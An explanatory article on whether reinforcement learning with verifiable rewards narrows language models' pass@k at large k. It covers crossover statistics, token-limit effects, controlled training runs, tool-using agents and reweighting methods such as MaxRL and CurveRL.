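Developers usually train a pretrained base model further before releasing it, often using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model makes several attempts at each training problem, a verifier marks them, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This usually raises pass@1, but some trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts per problem. Their pass@k curves start above the base model's curve and end below it, so a forecast for the base model may not hold for the released model.

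### Why two curves can cross

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easier and harder problems. On each attempt, the base model solves an easier problem with probability 0.3 and a harder one with probability 0.01. Training changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.001.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.155 | 0.534 | 0.817 | 1.000 |
| Trained model | 0.301 | 0.505 | 0.548 | 0.816 |

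The trained model scores almost twice as high at k = 1 but clearly lower from k = 10 on. After a few attempts, both models have solved nearly all of the easier problems, so which one scores higher depends on the harder problems.

Since pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ (the share of problems with a success probability of at least τ), the difference between two models is

D(k) = ∫ k(1 - τ)^(k - 1) × (Cover@τ of the trained model - Cover@τ of the base model) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

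The difference in pass@1 gives the total gap between the two Cover curves but not the thresholds at which they differ. A model can gain a lot at high thresholds while losing a little near zero, and as k grows the small loss outweighs the gain. Yang shows that D(k) can't change sign more often than the gap between the Cover curves does. In the example, that gap changes sign once, so the pass@k curves cross only once.

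### The dispute over what RLVR adds

The debate began when Yue and colleagues (2025) compared trained and base models for six RLVR algorithms. As Yang describes their result, the trained model led at k = 1, but the base model had overtaken it by k = 256. Yue and colleagues' main examples included four models from the open project SimpleRL-Zoo, three built on Qwen2.5 and one on Llama 3.1. When Yang re-evaluated them, the three Qwen models led their base models by 14 to 15 percentage points at k = 1 and trailed them by 1.7 to 2.5 points at k = 128.

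Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions that were already within its reach, without adding new ones. This reading is often called sharpening. The most common RLVR method, GRPO, gives some reason to expect it. For each problem, GRPO makes a group of attempts, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and weights it by

(reward - average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

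*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With p = 0.01 and eight attempts, this happens 92% of the time.

Wen and colleagues (2026) object to the metric, arguing that RLVR improves the reasoning itself, which CoT-Pass@k takes into account but pass@k does not measure. The objection is fair where answers are short enough to guess, because a base model that gives varied answers is more likely to guess correctly by chance.

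Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to short training. They trained ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for much longer than usual and on several kinds of tasks. They reported that it found solutions its base model missed even with extensive sampling, especially on tasks where the base model had been weak.

Whether the curves cross also depends on the problems. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 examples from six fields, including mathematics, code and logic. On AIME problems, the trained 7B model's curve crossed its base model's at k = 64, while the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, both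 trained models stayed ahead of their base models at large k.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen plenty of mathematics in pretraining but few such puzzles, so they had more to learn from RLVR on the puzzles. In a separate experiment that supports this, scores in mathematics, code and science rose even after training on other fields, while logic, simulation and table problems improved only with training on the same kind of problem. The AIME result is weaker evidence, because one year's contest has only 30 problems. Raising the temperature, or sampling from more of the unlikely tokens, also improved the trained models' pass@k at large k, so part of a crossover can come from the sampling settings.

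### Why separate error bars can't establish a crossover

Most of these comparisons rest on seeing two curves cross on a chart. Yang asks whether such a crossing could be due to chance. Error bars around each curve at each k don't show whether it is.

Both models attempt the same problems, so if the sample happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall and the difference hardly changes. On one of Yang's benchmarks, with 1,060 problems, the base model solved 33 that the trained model missed in 128 attempts, and the trained model solved 12 that the base model missed. The difference is 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6. If each model solved about 90% of the problems, separate 95% error bars for the two scores would extend about 1.8 points on either side and would overlap.

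Claiming a crossover also means claiming that the trained model is ahead at one value of k and behind at a larger one. Checking every k for one where the trained model is behind makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. The usual correction for multiple tests is too strict here, because estimates at neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts and are almost perfectly correlated.

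Yang's method works on the whole difference curve at once.

1. For each problem and each k, subtract the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's.
2. Average these differences over the problems to get D(k), and compute its standard error from their spread.
3. Draw one random number per problem from a normal distribution, multiply that problem's whole curve (measured from the average curve) by it, and average over the problems. Repeating this 4,000 times shows how far the curve could move by chance.
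4. In each repetition, record the largest movement at any k, in standard errors. The value that 95% of the repetitions stay below sets the width of a band around D(k).
5. Accept a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

Using the same random number at every k preserves the correlation between neighbouring estimates. In one simulated comparison, this raised the chance of detecting a real loss from 11% with the usual correction to 22%.

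### Public models and the token limit

Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. The token limit per attempt ranged from about 3,000 to 16,000, depending on the model. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH and half from the training set of the DeepScaleR model. The curves for all four SimpleRL-Zoo models visibly crossed those of their base models, between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the model based on Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion. It did so narrowly, because the top of its band fell below zero only from k = 114 and by less than 0.1 points. After a correction for testing several models, none of the nine had a confirmed crossover.

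The token limit had a large effect because an attempt that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as a failure, and base models often write longer answers than trained ones. Yang compared DeepScaleR, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base attempts cut off | DeepScaleR attempts cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at the largest k | Crossover |
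|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | -1.1 (k = 256) | visible, not confirmed |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | -1.5 (k = 64) | confirmed |

DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 under the 8k limit shrank by more than half once the limit was long enough for the base model to finish its answers. Cutting those answers short had also hidden DeepScaleR's loss at larger k.

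A token limit can also lower the trained model's score relative to its base model. On 542 programming problems with an 8k-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL both had a higher pass@1 than their base model and no confirmed loss at larger k. With a 2k-token limit, both scored below the base model at every k up to 64. At that limit, 61% to 82% of the trained models' attempts ran out of tokens, compared with 50% of the base model's.

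For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, and chose the analysis before sampling. Each model had 128 attempts per problem and a 32k-token limit.

| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Confirmed crossover | Range for the first k with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | -2.0 | yes | 11 to 61 |
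| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | -2.1 | yes | 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no | none found |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | -0.1 | no | none found |

The ProRL result counts against the idea that longer training removes crossovers, at least in competition mathematics, though Liu and colleagues' claim also covered other kinds of task. The two 7B models fit the pattern Cheng and colleagues saw on AIME, where the larger model's curves did not cross. But with only four models, which also differ in training data and methods, we can't tell whether size is the reason.

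### How many problems a test needs

The crossovers that weren't confirmed at shorter token limits may still be real, because many of the tests had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Yang estimated power by simulating new data from distributions fitted to the real results. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts per model, the chance of detecting ProRL's loss at the 16k limit was only 21%. Raising it to 80% would take 8,000 problems.

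Adding problems raised the test's power far more than adding attempts per problem, because extra attempts don't reduce the variation between problems. For DeepScaleR at the 16k limit, Yang compared two ways of dividing about a million attempts, using a 1% significance level. The test had 88% power with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per problem from each model, but only 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts.

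### Why some problems get worse

Yang found that sharpening can raise p on one hard problem and lower it on another with the same initial success rate, which makes its effect harder to forecast. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Splitting ProRL's attempts into halves gave 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and zero in both halves on the second, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference. A statistical test based on such splits detected the same kind of divergence in all 20 sets of results that Yang examined.

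An idealised formula for the outcome of reinforcement learning suggests a cause. In the formula, training raises the probability of each answer to some power, multiplies the correct ones by a constant for the reward, and rescales the total to 1. Suppose the power is 2, the constant is 5, and the base model's probability of answering correctly, p, is 0.10 on each of two problems. On the first problem, the errors are spread over 90 wrong answers at 1% each, and p rises to 0.85 after training. On the second, a single wrong answer has the other 90%, and p falls to 0.06. The two problems looked equally hard before training because p doesn't measure how concentrated the wrong answers are.

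This divergence lowers pass@k even when the average p improves. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers p to 0.0001, the chance falls to 2.5%, and gains on problems that the model would have solved anyway can't make up for the loss. Yang estimates that hard problems improved on average. If every problem had received the average change for its base difficulty, ProRL's crossover on the new problems would disappear and DeepScaleR's would move from k = 23 to k = 51.

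Yang attributes the losses to the few problems, typically 2% to 3%, that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did. On the new problems, each of the two models whose curves crossed the base model's had 33 of these. Removing them eliminates the crossover, but at k = 128 this is guaranteed, because the only remaining differences are problems that only the trained model solved. Some of the 33 are also due to chance. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR failed to solve 59% and ProRL 44%. An unchanged model with a success rate of 1/128 per attempt would fail all 128 new attempts 37% of the time. On those of the 27 that the trained models did solve, the median success rate rose sevenfold.

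The wrong answers are better evidence. On the 33 problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the trained models' attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that they did solve. In about half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. More than 99% of the attempts ended normally with a final answer, and Yang found no correct answers that the verifier had missed. ProRL had 22 such problems at the 16k limit, and 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

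Yang also took nine problems that ProRL kept failing and gave it the beginning of a correct solution by the base model for each. With the first 128 tokens, all 288 attempts failed. With 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, 17% of attempts succeeded, but five of the nine problems still had no success. On one olympiad problem, ProRL's output included the step needed for the correct answer, followed by text doubting that step and a return to the usual wrong answer.

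### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in many ways, so Yang also trained five models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these had groups of 4, 8 or 16 attempts, and the other had a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. Yang trained the fifth model by supervised fine-tuning on 1,405 worked solutions.

Yang tested the models on 3,000 new problems. Each model first made 256 attempts at every problem. Each model then made 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer. The other 2,300 were easy enough for every model that the difference in pass@k between models would be practically zero at larger k.

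| Trained model | First k with an estimated loss | Measured difference at k = 4096 | Forecast from 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | -0.33 points | +1.2 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | -0.57 | -1.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | -0.53 | -0.4 |
| GRPO, weaker penalty | 216 | -0.47 | -2.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | +0.80 | -0.3 |

The four GRPO models ended 10 to 17 problems behind the base model, out of 3,000. Only the model trained with groups of 8 had a crossover that met Yang's criterion, and by k = 4096 even its band included zero. The fine-tuned model finished 24 problems ahead of the base model, with its whole band above zero. It averaged 8.6 different answers per problem, compared with about 4 for the GRPO models and 18 for the base model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuned model learned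 from solutions that someone else had written.

Yang recorded the forecasts before drawing the 4,096 attempts. The forecasts placed the four GRPO crossovers between k = 196 and k = 321, close to where they occurred, but three of the four predictions were below 256, so they required no extrapolation. All 45 measured differences fell within the forecasts' 90% intervals. By k = 4096, those intervals were about 6 points wide, and the central forecast had the wrong sign for two of the five models, incorrectly predicting that the fine-tuned model would fall behind.

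### Tool-using agents

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found the opposite kind of crossover. They used PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts of up to T rounds of tool use each. Raising T can let an agent base one search on the result of another, which raising k does not. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality, so with one search per attempt it would have to guess.

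Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents. Each model then made 64 attempts at each test question. The table shows how many of the 100 questions in each category a model solved at least once when allowed up to five rounds.

| Questions | Base model | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
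| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO model scored 33.5% at k = 1, below the base model's 36.3%. It overtook the base model at around k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64. Neither model gained much after two rounds, so GRPO had not taught the agent to make longer chains of searches. It mainly improved how the agent used what it found.

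The growing lead is weak evidence of new capability, although Zhai and colleagues interpret it that way. It comes from five questions gained and one lost, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The base model might also solve a question it failed 64 times if it had more attempts. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is better supported. GRPO solved nine dependent-search questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse happened only once.

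Supervised fine-tuning did worse than GRPO at large k here, although it did better in Yang's experiment. In both cases, the method that kept more variety did better. Across 64 attempts at a question, the GRPO agent used an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 14.7 for the supervised fine-tuned model. Variety alone isn't enough, though, since the randomness of a model's token choices did not predict its pass@100 when Decugis and colleagues compared RLVR methods on programming.

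### Training for success at large k

One way to avoid a loss at large k is to give hard problems more influence during training. In an idealised form of GRPO with very large groups, a problem's weight is 1/√(p(1 - p)), which makes a problem with p = 0.01 count about five times as much as one with p = 0.5. A method called MaxRL uses 1/p instead, so the hard problem counts 50 times as much. This is equivalent to maximising the average of log p, and

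-log p = (1 - p) + (1 - p)²/2 + (1 - p)³/3 + ...

Each term is the failure rate at one value of k, divided by k. MaxRL therefore optimizes the whole pass@k curve, while training on the plain average reward improves only pass@1.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, also take into account how the other problems are going. Their weight is larger for a problem whose success rate is low compared with recent training problems, and larger when many of those problems have similar rates. They trained two Qwen3 base models on the same mathematics problems with each method. These are averages over five benchmarks:

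| Training | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

CurveRL's pass@k stayed above the base model's in nine of ten comparisons, with k up to 1,024 for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one. Sun and colleagues estimated pass@k by resampling recorded attempts with replacement, the biased shortcut described earlier. The bias is small at k = 64 but matters at the largest k, where they made only twice as many attempts as k. Several of the benchmarks are small, and the comparison has no paired tests.

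Decugis and colleagues fitted a version of the exponentiated power law to pass@k at different points in training. The exponent in k fell during training under every method except those that reward pass@k directly, which also had the highest pass@100 at the end of training. One of these methods credits a successful attempt only if the other seven attempts in its group failed. Such methods can stall until the model starts to succeed on problems it can't yet solve. Decugis and colleagues therefore propose a schedule called FADE that concentrates on hard problems early and shifts towards medium ones as success rates rise.

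Reweighting can't help when every attempt in a group fails, so Cai and colleagues add solutions from a teacher. They sample 256 attempts from the model at each training problem to find those it rarely or never solves, fine-tune it on about 20 teacher solutions to problems near the limit of what it can solve, and then run GRPO. After three such rounds with five models, average pass@256 on AIME and MATH problems was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

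The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that their base models had failed in all 256 attempts. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 that the base models had solved. Some of the gain may come from completing answers in a form the verifier could read. One starting model, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of only 15.2% on MATH, whereas Yang's 7B base model, from an earlier DeepSeek series, scored about 74% on harder problems with a 32k-token limit. The low MATH score suggests that many attempts ran out of tokens or gave unreadable answers.

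### Using a base model's forecast for its trained successor

The base model's forecast pass@k can be a reasonable first guess for the trained model's score at large k, but not at small k. On Yang's 1,060 problems, the four trained models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points above their base models at k = 1, and between 2.1 points below and 0.8 above at k = 128. Other training can change scores at large k much more. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary RLVR lowered the pass@256 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH from 73.6% to 55.4%, while CurveRL raised the 4B model's average pass@64 by 12 points.

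The base model's difficulty distribution, even if known exactly, would not determine the trained model's pass@k curve, because problems on which the base model has the same success probability p can have very different probabilities after training. A few problems whose probability drops to almost zero can account for most of the failure rate at large k. If training instead changed every small p to a constant times p^β, the tail exponent a would become a/β.

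The trained model therefore needs its own measurements and forecast. A developer who wants to know whether training helped at large k should test both models on the same problems, with enough attempts to support the claim and a token limit that few attempts reach. Before the training run, the best evidence is a trial of the same method on a smaller model. Its results may not carry over to a larger model, because the losses in pass@k that appeared at 1.5 billion parameters did not appear at 7 billion, and none of the models compared had more than 32 billion.
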